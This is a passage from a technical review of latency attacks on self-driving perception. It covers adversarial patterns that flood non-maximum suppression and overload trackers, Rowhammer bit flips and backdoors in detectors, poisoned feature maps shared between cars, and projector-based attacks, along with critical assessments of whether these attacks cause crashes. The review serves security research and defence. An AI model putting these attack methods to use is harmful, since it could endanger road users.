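Xia and colleagues suggest sticking the pattern on the camera lens or projecting it onto a surface ahead of the car. They tested neither, and the notes that accompany their code say that they did not optimise the patterns for physical use. Even a software test of brightness made a large difference. When they darkened the pictures by a fifth of the full brightness range, the number of candidates fell from about 15,500 to 6,100. Training the pattern on pictures of varying brightness raised the second figure to about 9,600. (Other researchers have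 projected such patterns onto real scenes, and a later section covers their results.)

### Tampering with the detector

An attacker can also slow NMS by altering the detector instead of the picture. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor, planted by poisoning the training data, that makes NMS take longer whenever the picture contains the trigger.

*Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) describes an attack that slows a detector by changing its stored parameters. It uses Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. The attacker must be able to run code on the same computer as the detector. Gu and colleagues report that changing 31 bits raised latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds, a factor of 20.4. The factor is large partly because the detector normally needed only about 3.5 milliseconds.

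### Testing the attacks under realistic conditions

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, tested whether these attacks would work outside the laboratory. They developed an evaluation framework called EVADE and applied it to the four attacks on NMS with public code:

- Phantom Sponges
- Overload
- Beyond PhantomSponges, a variant of Phantom Sponges with a different term for the area of the boxes
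- Daedalus, an attack from 2019 that shrinks boxes so that NMS cannot remove the false ones, originally to cause wrong detections

The researchers tested 15 YOLO models on three image datasets and timed NMS on seven hardware platforms. They concluded that NMS latency attacks, in their current form, are "just fantasy".

Gu and colleagues report in their survey that an attack computed for one YOLO model did not work on another version, or on a larger or smaller model of the same version. The universal patterns of Phantom Sponges and its variant also failed on new image datasets, even when both the old and new datasets showed road scenes. This is a serious weakness for attacks on cars, because a universal pattern is useful only if it works on streets that the attacker has not photographed.

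Repackaging a model offers less protection. All four attacks still worked when the researchers converted the same model to a different file format. Overload also worked after they rounded the model's numbers to 8 bits.

An attacker therefore has to know exactly which detector the car uses. Xia et al. argue that this is easy when a car runs published software, such as the open-source driving system Autoware with YOLOv5, because anyone can download the same parameters. But a manufacturer that trains its own detector probably doesn't publish its parameters. Shapira et al. and Chen et al. both tried computing one attack against several detectors at once, which might help an attacker who can list the likely models but is unlikely to help much against a detector the attacker has never seen.

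### The hardware results

Monteuuis and colleagues also asked whether NMS could take long enough to matter. They assumed that a car or other application can allow between 100 and 500 milliseconds. On a graphics processor, NMS would have needed more candidates than a YOLO model can produce to exceed even the lower limit. On an ordinary processor, an attack on YOLOv5 could reach 2 seconds, while one on YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds. This difference is about what one would expect, because YOLOv8 produces a third as many candidates and so needs at most a ninth of the comparisons, which would reduce 2 seconds to about 0.22.

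These conclusions are partly calculated. According to Gu and colleagues, the researchers timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets of boxes and combined the results with the time limits, rather than timing every attack on every platform. The method is reasonable because the number of candidates largely determines how long NMS takes, as the Overload experiments showed. However, it could miss delays in a real car, where the graphics processor may have to run several other networks at the same time.

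The results also seem to conflict with the 213 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on the Jetson NX. That board may be slower than those in the newer study, or part of its NMS may have run on the CPU. Gu and colleagues overstate the omissions in the original papers when they say that these left out the most important settings, including picture size, confidence threshold and the version of NMS. Shapira and colleagues give the threshold and the version of NMS, and Chen and colleagues give the picture size and the maximum number of candidates. But without the full settings of both studies, the conflict is hard to resolve.

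The Groundswell timings do not conflict with the study, because a detector that takes 41.4 milliseconds exceeds a 30-millisecond limit but not a 100-millisecond one.

The study covered only the YOLO family and left out DetStorm, a newer projector-based attack, because its code was not public. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that DetStorm has the same weaknesses as Phantom Sponges, but Gu and colleagues note that this was inferred, not tested. The study also found that three defences worked against all four attacks, though what those defences limit needs a closer look (discussed in the section on limiting computation).

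The evidence suggests that flooding NMS alone would add little delay in a car that runs a recent YOLO model on a GPU. The risk is greater on a small computer with an older detector, especially if NMS runs on the CPU and the detector's parameters are public.

### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors, such as RT-DETR and some versions of YOLOv10 and YOLO26, do not need NMS because they learn to report each object only once. They have a fixed number of output slots (300 in RT-DETR), and training assigns each object to exactly one of them. The network learns to give that slot a high confidence and the others a low one, so there are few duplicates to remove.

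Flooding such a detector with false objects changes the contents of its slots but not their number. The network still performs the same operations, and no later step compares all the boxes with one another. Gu and colleagues report that when they attacked these three detectors on a Jetson board, running time stayed within 1% of normal.

Many systems still use non-maximum suppression (NMS). Xia and colleagues cite a comparison in which 11 of 12 detectors used it, but the comparison dates from 2021 and concerned underwater robots, so it is weak evidence about cars today. Removing NMS also doesn't stop the detector from passing on false objects, which *TrackFlood* (2026) uses to overload the tracker instead.

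## Overloading trackers, lidar processing and data shared between vehicles

A detector processes each frame separately, so false objects slow it down only while they are in the picture. The tracker that receives its output keeps a record of earlier frames, where false objects can accumulate.

### How a tracker follows objects

A car's software needs to know that the pedestrian in this frame is the same person as in the last one, because it works out speed and direction from successive positions. The tracker's record of one such object is called a track. Most trackers in driving software, including those in the open-source platforms Apollo and Autoware, use a method called tracking by detection. For every frame, the tracker goes through four steps:

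1. It predicts where each existing track should be by now, usually with a Kalman filter, which extrapolates from the object's recent positions and speed.
2. It builds a cost matrix with one row per track and one column per detection. Each entry measures how badly that detection fits that track.
3. It chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.
4. It updates the matched tracks, starts new tracks from unmatched detections, and deletes tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

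Suppose the tracker is following a car and a cyclist and receives three detections. Their assignment costs are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 for the car, and 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0 for the cyclist. Pairing the car with the first detection and the cyclist with the second gives the lowest total, 0.5. The third detection fits neither, so the tracker starts a new track from it.

With M tracks and N detections, the matrix has M × N entries. Choosing the pairs can take longer still. The worst-case time of the usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, grows with the cube of M or N, whichever is larger, according to *TrackFlood*.

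A tracker keeps a track for a short time after its object disappears, since the object may only be hidden, like a cyclist passing behind a van. A common setting is 30 frames, or one second of video at 30 frames per second.

### How false tracks accumulate

Many detectors report at most a fixed number of objects per frame. An attacker can get round this limit by showing different false objects in successive frames. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about a defence, gives an example with a limit of five detections per frame and a tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for four frames. The table shows a version in which the attacker has four groups of five false objects, each in a different part of the picture, and the tracker deletes a track at its fourth consecutive missed frame.

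| Frame | False objects shown | Tracks before the frame | Matrix entries | Tracks after the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group A | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Group B | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | Group C | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| 4 | Group D | 15 | 75 | 20 |
| 5 | Group A again | 20 | 100 | 20 |

Group A returns in frame 5 after three frames away, just in time for the tracker to match it to its old tracks. Group B returns in frame 6, and so on. The detector never reports more than five objects at once, but the tracker has to fill in 100 matrix entries per frame, compared with four for a real scene with two pedestrians.

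With a limit of N detections per frame and a retention period of R frames, a tracker can hold up to about R × N tracks, which means up to about R × N² matrix entries per frame. If N = 500 and R = 30, that is 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million entries. Lowering N reduces both, but makes the detector drop real objects in a crowded street.

### SlowTrack

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this weakness to attack the whole camera pipeline, from detector to tracker. It divides the picture into regions and schedules which region should contain false objects in each frame. Some trackers ignore a new object until it has appeared in several consecutive frames, so the attack first keeps false objects in each region for that long. It places them there again shortly before the region's tracks would expire.

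The search for the pixel changes aims to keep them small, raise the confidence of the false boxes, shrink those boxes so that NMS removes fewer, and place returning boxes where the tracker predicts its lost tracks will be. The last aim had a fairly small effect in one test, where the attack increased the number of tracks by 73.5 times the ordinary number with it and by 66.9 times without it.

Ma and colleagues tested four pipelines on two sets of videos and three graphics cards, for 24 settings in all. On average, the attack increased tracking time by 453.8 times and total pipeline time by 28.4 times. The tracking average depends heavily on one pipeline, FairMOT, on one set of driving videos, where the increases ranged from 1,573 to 2,648 times across the three cards. Without those three settings, the average is about 210 times. The tracker probably had very little to do on those videos without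 the attack.

The table gives absolute times per frame, which are easier to compare, for street videos processed on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card that some self-driving cars have used. It also includes Phantom Sponges and Overload, which attack only the detector but slow the tracker too because some of their false boxes reach it. The times for ordinary frames are calculated from the reported increases.

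| Pipeline | Ordinary frame | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT with YOLOv5 | about 21 ms | 199 ms | 411 ms | 1,082 ms |
| FairMOT | about 44 ms | 359 ms | 914 ms | 1,731 ms |
| ByteTrack | about 60 ms | 188 ms | 427 ms | 621 ms |
| BoT-SORT | about 156 ms | 2,460 ms | 3,195 ms | 4,101 ms |

To see whether such delays cause crashes, Ma and colleagues ran Apollo in a driving simulator with two scenarios: another vehicle changing lanes, and a junction with a stop sign. They did not feed attacked pictures to the simulated car. They modelled the delay from their measurements and added it to Apollo's perception. With SlowTrack's delays, the car crashed in 76 of 80 runs, or 95%. The figure of about 30% that they give for earlier attacks averages 20% for Phantom Sponges and 41% for Overload. The car never crashed without an attack. (How a delay turns into a crash,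 and how far such simulations can be trusted, is the subject of the next section.)

SlowTrack requires full knowledge of the detector, but not of the tracker's exact settings. The attacker also has to change the pixels of each frame according to the schedule, which in practice means gaining access to the connection between the camera and the computer. A variant confined to a patch slowed the SORT pipeline even more, but Ma and colleagues tested it only digitally and left the patch's size and position to future work. They say it is unclear whether the attack would work in the physical world.

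*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, later argued that SlowTrack's schedule would lose most of its effect outdoors, where an attacker with a projector can use only the road and the walls in view. If these surfaces have room for 60 false objects, showing all of them at once gives 60 tracks and a 60 × 60 matrix. Rotating through three groups of 20 still gives only 60 tracks, and the matrix shrinks to 60 × 20. The schedule helps only when the detector's limit restricts the attacker, and outdoors the available surface is likely to run out first.

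### A second measurement, on an embedded computer

The TrackShield experiments partly check these results by running the attack against ByteTrack on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin board, with the detector limited to 500 objects per frame. On the street video MOT17-02, the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose 43-fold, from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds per frame. The whole pipeline took only about 4.5 times as long because the detector's own time did not change.

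Ma and colleagues had found larger increases for ByteTrack on an RTX 2080 Ti, about 170 times for tracking and 10 times for the whole pipeline. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed and the newer experiment used only the part of SlowTrack's objective that raises confidence. It also set no limit on how much the pixels could change, giving the attacker more freedom than in the original work.

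The attack produced similar slowdowns on five other videos. It barely worked on a seventh, where the number of tracks rose only from 41.5 to 50.2 and the pipeline took 6% longer.

Trackers that also compare what objects look like can slow down much more. *TrackShield* reports one run of the same attack against a version of BoT-SORT that passes every detected object through a second neural network. Tracking time rose from 109 milliseconds to 26.65 seconds per frame, and the second network took roughly 11 seconds of that. This single run suggests that a tracker designed to be more accurate can also be easier to overload.

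Tracking accuracy collapsed under the attack. The usual score, MOTA, is

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / real objects

where each object counts once in every frame in which it appears. On ordinary frames, the tracker missed 3,860 of 12,075 real objects, reported 1,175 false ones and switched identities 89 times, for a score of 57.6%. Under attack, it missed 8,263, reported 189,508 false ones and switched identities 752 times, for a score of −1,544%. (This test used separate detector settings.)

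A car on the road cannot compute this score because it has no labels for the real objects. But there are about 470 false objects per frame in a street that normally has about 30 real ones, so software could detect the attack just by counting objects. The false objects may also cause trouble before the delay does, because a planner that treats them as real would probably brake.

### Overloading the tracker behind a detector without NMS

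TrackFlood applies the same idea to detectors that do not need NMS. False objects do not slow these detectors, so TrackFlood targets only the tracker.

Their objective rewards both the number of confident detections and the distance between them, because false boxes crowded into one spot may merge into a single track, while boxes spread across the picture each start their own. For each detector, they computed one universal perturbation from driving videos and tested it on 593 other frames, again on a Jetson AGX Orin. The smaller perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The stress test allowed changes of up to 32, which a person would be much more likely to notice.

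The table shows the factor by which the median time for detection and tracking increased, and the share of frames that took longer than 33 milliseconds, the time between frames at 30 frames per second. OC-SORT tracks objects by motion alone.

| Detector | ByteTrack, limit 8 | OC-SORT, limit 8 | ByteTrack, limit 32 | OC-SORT, limit 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47 (0%) | 2.11 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) | 13.54 (100%) |
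| YOLO26-n | 1.18 (0%) | 1.37 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09 (0%) | 1.11 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) | 2.19 (78%) |

At the smaller strength, the attack missed its goal with both trackers in the table. Another tracker, BoT-SORT with a correction for camera movement, exceeded 33 milliseconds on 9 to 85% of frames. However, it also did so on 6 to 70% of frames when the limit was 4 and the attack had almost no effect, so the attack did not cause most of those late frames.

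The two YOLO models are the smallest in their families, so they leave the tracker a lot of spare time. With YOLOv10-n and ByteTrack, 99% of frames finished within 10 milliseconds even at limit 8. A car with a larger detector would have less spare time, although the same added delay would increase its total processing time by a smaller factor.

The number of false objects explains much of the difference from SlowTrack. In one set of runs at limit 8, the attack raised the average number of detections per frame from 5.9 to 14.2 with YOLOv10-n and from 22.8 to 65.4 with RT-DETR-l, far fewer than the hundreds SlowTrack produced. In the stress test, YOLOv10-n produced 238 detections per frame.

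Many of the false objects were things like chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. Driving software that discards such classes before tracking would remove some of them. The researchers did not test an attack that creates only false road users, or measure tracking accuracy. Like SlowTrack, the attack assumes full knowledge of the detector and direct access to the camera's data. It is easier to run than SlowTrack because its pattern never changes, but it has not been shown to work when a camera captures the pattern through its lens.

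### What an attacker can slow down in lidar processing

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a list of the positions in space from which light came back. A detector then finds vehicles and pedestrians in the cloud. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *SlowLiDAR*, examined which steps of this process take longer on some inputs:

- Pre-processing sorts the points into a grid of cells. Its time grows in direct proportion to the number of points, so an attacker would have to add a great many to slow it noticeably.
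- The neural network processes a grid of fixed size, so its number of operations is generally fixed.
- Post-processing discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the others and applies NMS. The number of boxes varies widely between inputs.

The weak point is therefore the same as in a camera-based detector: NMS takes longest when many boxes pass the filter and few of them overlap. The SlowLiDAR objective accordingly raises confidence and penalises every pair of boxes by

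√S₁ × √S₂ / D

where S₁ and S₂ are the areas of the two boxes and D is the distance between their centres. Small boxes that lie far apart have the lowest penalty.

The attacker can move existing points slightly or add new ones. Some lidar detectors record only whether a cell contains a point, so a small movement has no effect until the point crosses into another cell, and a gradient search gets no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no rule with a smooth approximation during the search. To add points, they first scattered many candidates at random and kept those to which the objective was most sensitive, because a search that starts in an empty part of the scene tends to get stuck.

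They tested the attack on six lidar detectors. Some view the point cloud from above, as Apollo does, while others divide space into small blocks, as Autoware does. They report that it slowed the detectors significantly and worked consistently across different hardware and software implementations.

This result provides little evidence about what an attacker could do from the roadside. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker can alter the lidar's data after the sensor has recorded it, and Gu and colleagues class the evidence as digital only in their survey. Such an attacker could also delete the points representing a pedestrian, which seems a more direct way to cause a crash. Liu and colleagues do offer a way to attack several detectors at once, for an attacker who does not know which one the car uses.

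### Messages from another car

Cooperative perception means that cars exchange sensor information by radio, so that each can detect objects it cannot see itself, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. Cars could send three kinds of data:

- Raw sensor data keeps all the detail, but one lidar frame can take up 4 megabytes, too much for the available radio channels.
- Lists of detected objects are small, but each car then detects objects from its own data alone, which reduces accuracy.
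- Feature maps are a compromise. Each car runs the first part of a neural network on its lidar data and sends the resulting grid of numbers. The receiving car merges the grids and runs the rest of the network on the result.

*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that exchange feature maps. A hostile car adds carefully chosen numbers to the map it sends, which makes the receiving car's detector produce many false boxes and slows its non-maximum suppression (NMS). The attacker does not have to move lidar points or account for lenses and weather, because the receiving software reads the altered numbers exactly as sent.

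Timing is a harder problem because the attacker has only the other car's previous feature map when it prepares a message. It therefore shifts and rotates that map to account for how the car has moved since. This made the attack considerably more effective against three of the four systems tested.

The four systems are published research models, and the test data came from a driving simulator. The table shows the average time per lidar frame on an RTX 2080 Super and the share of frames that took more than 1.5 seconds, which Wang and colleagues count as a successful attack.

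| System | Boxes before NMS, normal → attacked | Time, normal → attacked | Frames over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 44 → 1,236 | 0.039 → 2.981 s | 99.6% |
| CoAlign | 47 → 1,603 | 0.050 → 4.078 s | 100% |
| V2VAM | 21 → 340 | 0.042 → 1.011 s | 15.3% |
| Where2comm | 19 → 506 | 0.051 → 2.251 s | 96.9% |

The paper's reported increase of more than 90-fold, with 100% success, applies to CoAlign. That figure is the average of the increases for individual frames. Dividing CoAlign's average time under attack by its average time without the attack gives about 82. The increase for V2VAM was 22.8-fold. On a faster RTX 4090, CoAlign still took 1.7 seconds per frame, but the other three systems almost never exceeded 1.5 seconds.

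These delays are surprisingly long for so few boxes. In the Groundswell experiments, Xia and colleagues found that NMS processed 19,000 camera boxes in 31 milliseconds on an RTX 3090. CoAlign's 1,603 boxes allow at most 1.3 million comparisons, compared with 180 million for the camera boxes, yet the frame took over 100 times as long. Lidar boxes can point in any direction, which makes each comparison harder, but that and the different graphics card can hardly explain the gap. The research code probably compares the boxes one after another on the CPU. If so, a manufacturer could avoid most of the delay by improving the software, without changing the network.

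The "real-world vehicle testbed" in the paper is a real car's onboard computer. Wang and colleagues loaded the simulated lidar data onto it and imitated the radio messages in software. The test shows how long that computer takes, but not whether an attack would work over a real radio link with delays and lost messages. They report that the attacker needs 50 milliseconds per iteration. If this means each of the ten steps in their search, a complete attack takes half a second, during which a moving car's surroundings can change considerably.

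ROBOSAC, an existing defence against false messages, made the delay worse. It looks for the car sending them by running perception repeatedly with messages from different groups of cars, and each repetition could include the slow step. On AttFusion, the slowdown rose from 81-fold to 778-fold. ROBOSAC did restore detection accuracy, which the attack had reduced to zero.

The attacker needs control of a car whose messages others accept, and full knowledge of the victim's model. That knowledge may be easier to get here than in an attack on a camera. Two cars can merge their feature maps only if their networks produce compatible ones, so a hostile participant may already have a copy of the victim's model. Wang and colleagues note that newer designs let cars with different models cooperate, which would remove this advantage, but they have not tested an attack on those designs.

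Exposure also depends on how many cars exchange feature maps, and there is little sign that cars on sale do so. The study names no production vehicle that uses any of the four systems, and carmakers would first have to agree on a shared format or a common network. Cars that exchange only short warnings or lists of objects are not exposed to this attack, because the receiving car never feeds what it receives into its detector. For now, the attack mainly concerns designers of future systems, who could keep each car's own detection running separately so that a slow message delays only the shared view.

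## When slow perception makes a vehicle miss a deadline or crash

Tracking is only one of several steps between the camera and the brakes, so a car whose tracker takes 450 times as long as usual does not take 450 times as long to react. Whether the car crashes also depends on how long the other steps take, how much delay it can tolerate and what it does when a result is late.

### From one slow stage to a missed deadline

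Suppose a perception pipeline normally takes a time T per frame, and the attacked stage accounts for a share f of it. That stage takes fT and the others take (1 − f)T. If the attack makes the stage take A times as long, the new total is

(1 − f)T + AfT = T × (1 + f(A − 1))

so the whole pipeline slows by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1). (The formula for battery life has the same form, with power in place of time.) The pipeline misses a deadline D if the new total exceeds D. Gu and colleagues rearrange this as

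A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

If a pipeline needs 25 milliseconds per frame and has a deadline of 50, an attacked stage that takes 5% of the processing time, or 1.25 milliseconds, has to slow more than 21-fold before the pipeline misses the deadline. If the stage took half of the processing time, a slowdown of just over threefold would be enough. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, the 5% stage would have to slow more than 61-fold.

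The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack changes nothing else. In one digital test of SlowPerception, tracking normally took about 2 of the pipeline's 9 milliseconds, and the attack made tracking take 1,367 times as long. The formula predicts that the whole pipeline would take 305 times as long, and Ma and colleagues measured 306 times.

Some stages in a car run in parallel. If the planner waits for both a camera branch and a lidar branch, slowing a camera stage adds no delay until the camera branch takes longer than the lidar branch, so the formula overstates the damage. If several networks share a graphics processor, the attacked stage may slow the others too, in which case the formula understates the damage. The attacker may also be able to choose which stages run. Gu and colleagues' AESOP attack on pipelines of several models increased the number of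 operations 2,407-fold by steering inputs along the path that requires the most computation. Attacking only the most vulnerable model increased it 117-fold.

The formula also covers only a single frame. If the pipeline needs 100 milliseconds per frame and queues every frame from a camera that records 30 per second, 20 frames are waiting after one second, and the next frame waits two seconds to be processed.

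### From delay to distance

A car moving at speed v travels a distance of v × t during a delay t. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h or 45 mph), it travels 2 metres in 100 milliseconds and 20 metres in one second.

The car also relies on each result until the next one arrives. If a pipeline takes 0.9 seconds per frame and handles one frame at a time, each result is 0.9 seconds old when it arrives and 1.8 seconds old when the next one replaces it. An event just after the camera captures a frame can therefore go unnoticed for 1.8 seconds, while the car travels 36 metres at this speed.

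Distance to the car ahead gives some protection. If two cars drive at the same speed and brake equally hard, the rear car hits the front one only if its delay in braking is longer than the time gap between them. The 1.8-second delay would therefore cause a crash with a one-second gap, but a two-second gap would be just enough to prevent it.

### What a car can do with a late result

When perception is late, a car can reuse its last estimate and assume that everything has kept moving at the same speed. This works well for short delays. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its estimated position is wrong by 3 centimetres after 0.1 seconds, 3 metres after one second and about 19 metres after 2.5 seconds.

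The car can also drop waiting frames and process only the newest, which stops the queue from growing. But each frame still takes as long to process, and the car sees less of what happens in between. In AESOP's tests of defences such as limited queues, the pipeline either handled far fewer inputs or discarded 96.7% of its data, according to Gu and colleagues.

Radar and lidar may help, since they can detect a vehicle ahead without the camera, but they cannot read the colour of a traffic light. Systems that merge camera and lidar data also need both to show the same moment. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe this strict need for synchronisation as itself a vulnerability. A car that falls back on lidar therefore has to leave out late camera data or match it with lidar data from when the picture was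 taken.

Finally, the car can brake or stop. Gu and colleagues point out that the attack then makes the car unavailable instead of causing a collision. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in a motorway lane. A driver supervising the system can brake too, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

The same delay can therefore have different results. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. An attack delays perception by 0.9 seconds, during which the car covers 18 metres. The table compares a car that waits for the late result with one that starts an emergency stop if a result takes longer than 0.2 seconds.

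| Ahead of the car | Waits for the result | Brakes after 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 35 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 11 m/s (41 km/h) | Stops 6 m short |
| Pedestrian at 60 m | Stops 17 m short | Stops 31 m short |
| Empty road | Drives on | Stops for no reason |

### SlowPerception's projected patterns

Most of the evidence that someone could cause such a delay from outside the car comes from two attacks, both of which use a projector. One of them, SlowPerception, projects a looping video of patterns onto surfaces such as walls. Each pattern makes the detector report many small false objects. Some patterns produce wide bounding boxes and others tall ones, so the tracker does not match boxes from one pattern to the next and starts new tracks instead.

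Most trackers do not report a new track until several consecutive frames have confirmed it, so few of the false tracks reach the software that plans the car's path. In one digital test, the tracker held about 2,400 tracks but reported only 3.9 on average, compared with 13.2 under SlowTrack's schedule. Ma and colleagues wanted the tracker to report few tracks because a car that reacts to many false objects may stop before the delay can cause a crash.

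For the physical test, they set up a projector costing about $500 in car parks at their institution. They filmed the projected patterns with a moving camera that imitated a car making a left turn or a U-turn. They then ran the videos through YOLOv5 and three trackers on three desktop or server computers and timed the processing. The table shows the range of total times per frame. The first two columns are for public driving videos, first without the patterns and then with them added digitally.

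| Tracker | Ordinary video | Patterns added digitally | Patterns projected and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 0.01–0.02 s | 2.7–4.1 s | 1.3–1.7 s |
| OC-SORT | 0.01–0.02 s | 2.9–5.7 s | 0.8–1.1 s |
| BoostTrack+ | 0.04–0.12 s | 10.3–24.7 s | 3.7–5.7 s |

Ma and colleagues report an average of 2.5 seconds for the filmed patterns, although their individual figures average about 2.4. BoostTrack+ raises the average considerably because, like the slowest version of BoT-SORT, it also compares what objects look like.

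Ma and colleagues ran the crash tests entirely in simulators. They delayed the simulated car's perception by about 0.9 seconds, the average delay measured with OC-SORT, rather than by 2.5 seconds. In one scenario, another vehicle moved into the lane of a car running Apollo. The Apollo car crashed in 8 of 10 runs at 25 mph and in all 20 runs at 30 and 35 mph. In the other scenario, a car running a different driving system drove past a stop sign in all 30 runs.

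The reported 97% averages these two outcomes, so it is not a pure collision rate, although Gu and colleagues list it as one. The collision rate was 93%. With the shorter delays that the researchers measured when they projected Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack patterns, which they put at roughly 0.3 seconds, the car never crashed. It missed the stop sign in only 2 of the 60 runs. (SlowTrack's 95% crash rate came from the much longer delays it caused digitally.)

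The simulated cars received the delay but not the false objects, and Ma and colleagues do not say what fallback the cars had. They did not attack a real car, because of the cost and danger. The experiment shows that a projected pattern can slow this software and that a 0.9-second delay can cause a simulated crash, but nobody has yet shown both in the same car.

### DetStorm's changing patterns

A fixed pattern projected onto a wall may stop working when a vehicle or pedestrian passes in front of it. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DetStorm, an attack designed to adapt to such changes. Before the attack, the attacker computes one pattern for each kind of surface, such as road, building or car. During the attack, a camera films the scene and software divides the picture into zones, excluding the sky and other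 areas where projection is impossible. The software then combines the patterns for the surfaces in those zones into a single image for the projector.

In simulated tests on driving pictures, DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506%, to about six times the normal number. The longest delay in real-world experiments was 8.1 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second would travel 162 metres. SlowPerception's 2.5 seconds is an average, so the two delays are not directly comparable. Muller and colleagues ran their tests on five graphics processor models, including embedded boards and the hardware of an autonomous vehicle.

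Purdue University's announcement, *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems*, quotes Muller comparing the effect to a car that sees so much at once that it freezes. Delays far shorter than 8.1 seconds can cause a collision. In simulator tests with Autoware, Muller and colleagues found that delays of 0.27 seconds or more caused collisions. Delays of about 0.27 seconds did almost no harm in the SlowPerception simulations, so the delay a car can tolerate depends on the situation and the driving software.

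Two of the DetStorm researchers, Monteuuis and Petit, also worked on EVADE, which found strong evidence that the NMS attacks it tested have little practical impact. The two results are partly compatible, because DetStorm's false objects also add to the tracker's work, and EVADE's conclusion about hardware covers only NMS.

### Daylight, distance, motion and the choice of model

SlowPerception reports similar delays in two car-park scenes, one lit about twice as strongly as the other. Sunlight would change the lighting far more. A projector in this price range typically emits around 3,000 lumens, which adds 300 lux when spread over ten square metres of wall. Direct sun provides tens of thousands of lux, so the pattern would change the wall's brightness by a few per cent at most. Muller and colleagues note that stronger patterns need more powerful and expensive projectors, and such patterns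 are also easier for people to see. The attack seems much more plausible at night or in a car park than on a sunny street.

The attack also depends on how much of the camera's picture the patterned surface fills, and it can depend on the surface's colour. False objects appear only on or near the pattern, and Ma and colleagues found that the delay grows disproportionately with the area the pattern covers. A wall that fills much of the picture from 5 metres away fills very little of it from 50. Muller and colleagues found that Phantom Sponges patterns computed from dark pictures worked only on dark surfaces such as roads and shadows.

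To help their patterns work despite some movement, Ma and colleagues randomly rotated them by up to 5 degrees and resized them to between 60 and 90% of the original during the search. Their videos cover ordinary manoeuvres in a car park, but an attacker has much less time at road speed. At 20 metres per second, a car that needs 2.5 seconds per frame travels 50 metres between results, so it may have passed the wall before a second slow result arrives.

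Ma and colleagues suggest mounting the projector on a nearby vehicle or a drone so that it can follow the car. The attacker would then have to keep the pattern on suitable surfaces while everything moves. DetStorm's camera addresses part of this problem, but it captures the scene from the attacker's position, not the victim's.

The hardest requirement for an attacker may be knowing which detector the vehicle uses. SlowPerception does not require knowledge of the exact tracker, but its patterns depend heavily on the detector. In digital tests with SORT, patterns computed for YOLOv5 produced a delay of 4.1 seconds on that detector. With YOLOv4 and YOLOv3, the pipeline took only 0.03 and 0.02 seconds. When the researchers computed patterns for YOLOv5 and YOLOv4 together, YOLOv4 took 8.7 seconds, but YOLOv3 still took about 0.03. YOLOv3 slowed to 4.4 seconds only when they included it in the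 calculation too.

The attack worked only on detectors used to calculate its patterns, although Ma and colleagues present this as success against unknown detectors. A manufacturer's private model would therefore probably be safe from these particular patterns.

### Old information at a traffic light

In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group behind Overload) studied delay in a different kind of detector. Their simulated car uses Pix2Seq, which writes its detections token by token like a language model, and the attack delays the end marker. Processing an image normally took 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, but about 3.2 seconds under attack. At that rate, the car would get only 12 or 13 results in a 40-second run instead of about 400.

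The car's controller could compensate for some delay by assuming that other vehicles kept their speed. According to Chen and colleagues, such predictions usually reach only about 2 seconds ahead, so they could not cover the 3.2-second delay. In tests where the car followed another vehicle, it collided in all 40 runs under attack, and there were no collisions without the attack.

The delay alone may not have caused all of these crashes, because the attack also made the detector give wrong answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but did not separate the two effects. A simulation that delayed correct results by the same 3.2 seconds would have shown how much the delay contributed.

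In their traffic-light tests, the outcome depended on whether and how the light changed during the delay. If it turned red, the car still detected green and drove through. If it turned green, the car started late. If the colour did not change, the delay made no difference. The simulated light was green for 20 seconds and red for 15. A car that acts at a random moment on an image 3.2 seconds old has a 3.2/35, or about 9%, chance of mistaking red for green. The chance of mistaking green for red is the same, and in the remaining 82% of cases the image shows the right colour.

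Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. They argue that someone could gain this knowledge by buying or renting the car and reverse-engineering it, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot. They suggest delivering the attack through a sticker on the camera or a pattern on a billboard, but tested it only in simulation. Pix2Seq is an unusual choice for a car, so the 3.2-second figure is weak evidence of the delay in vehicles that use YOLO or a similar detector.

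### Tests on small self-driving vehicles

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports attacks on small, slow vehicles as they drove. The measurements come from a Yahboom X3, a wheeled robot with a Jetson Orin NX board, which followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. An image network predicted the point on the road to steer towards. The researchers ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack.

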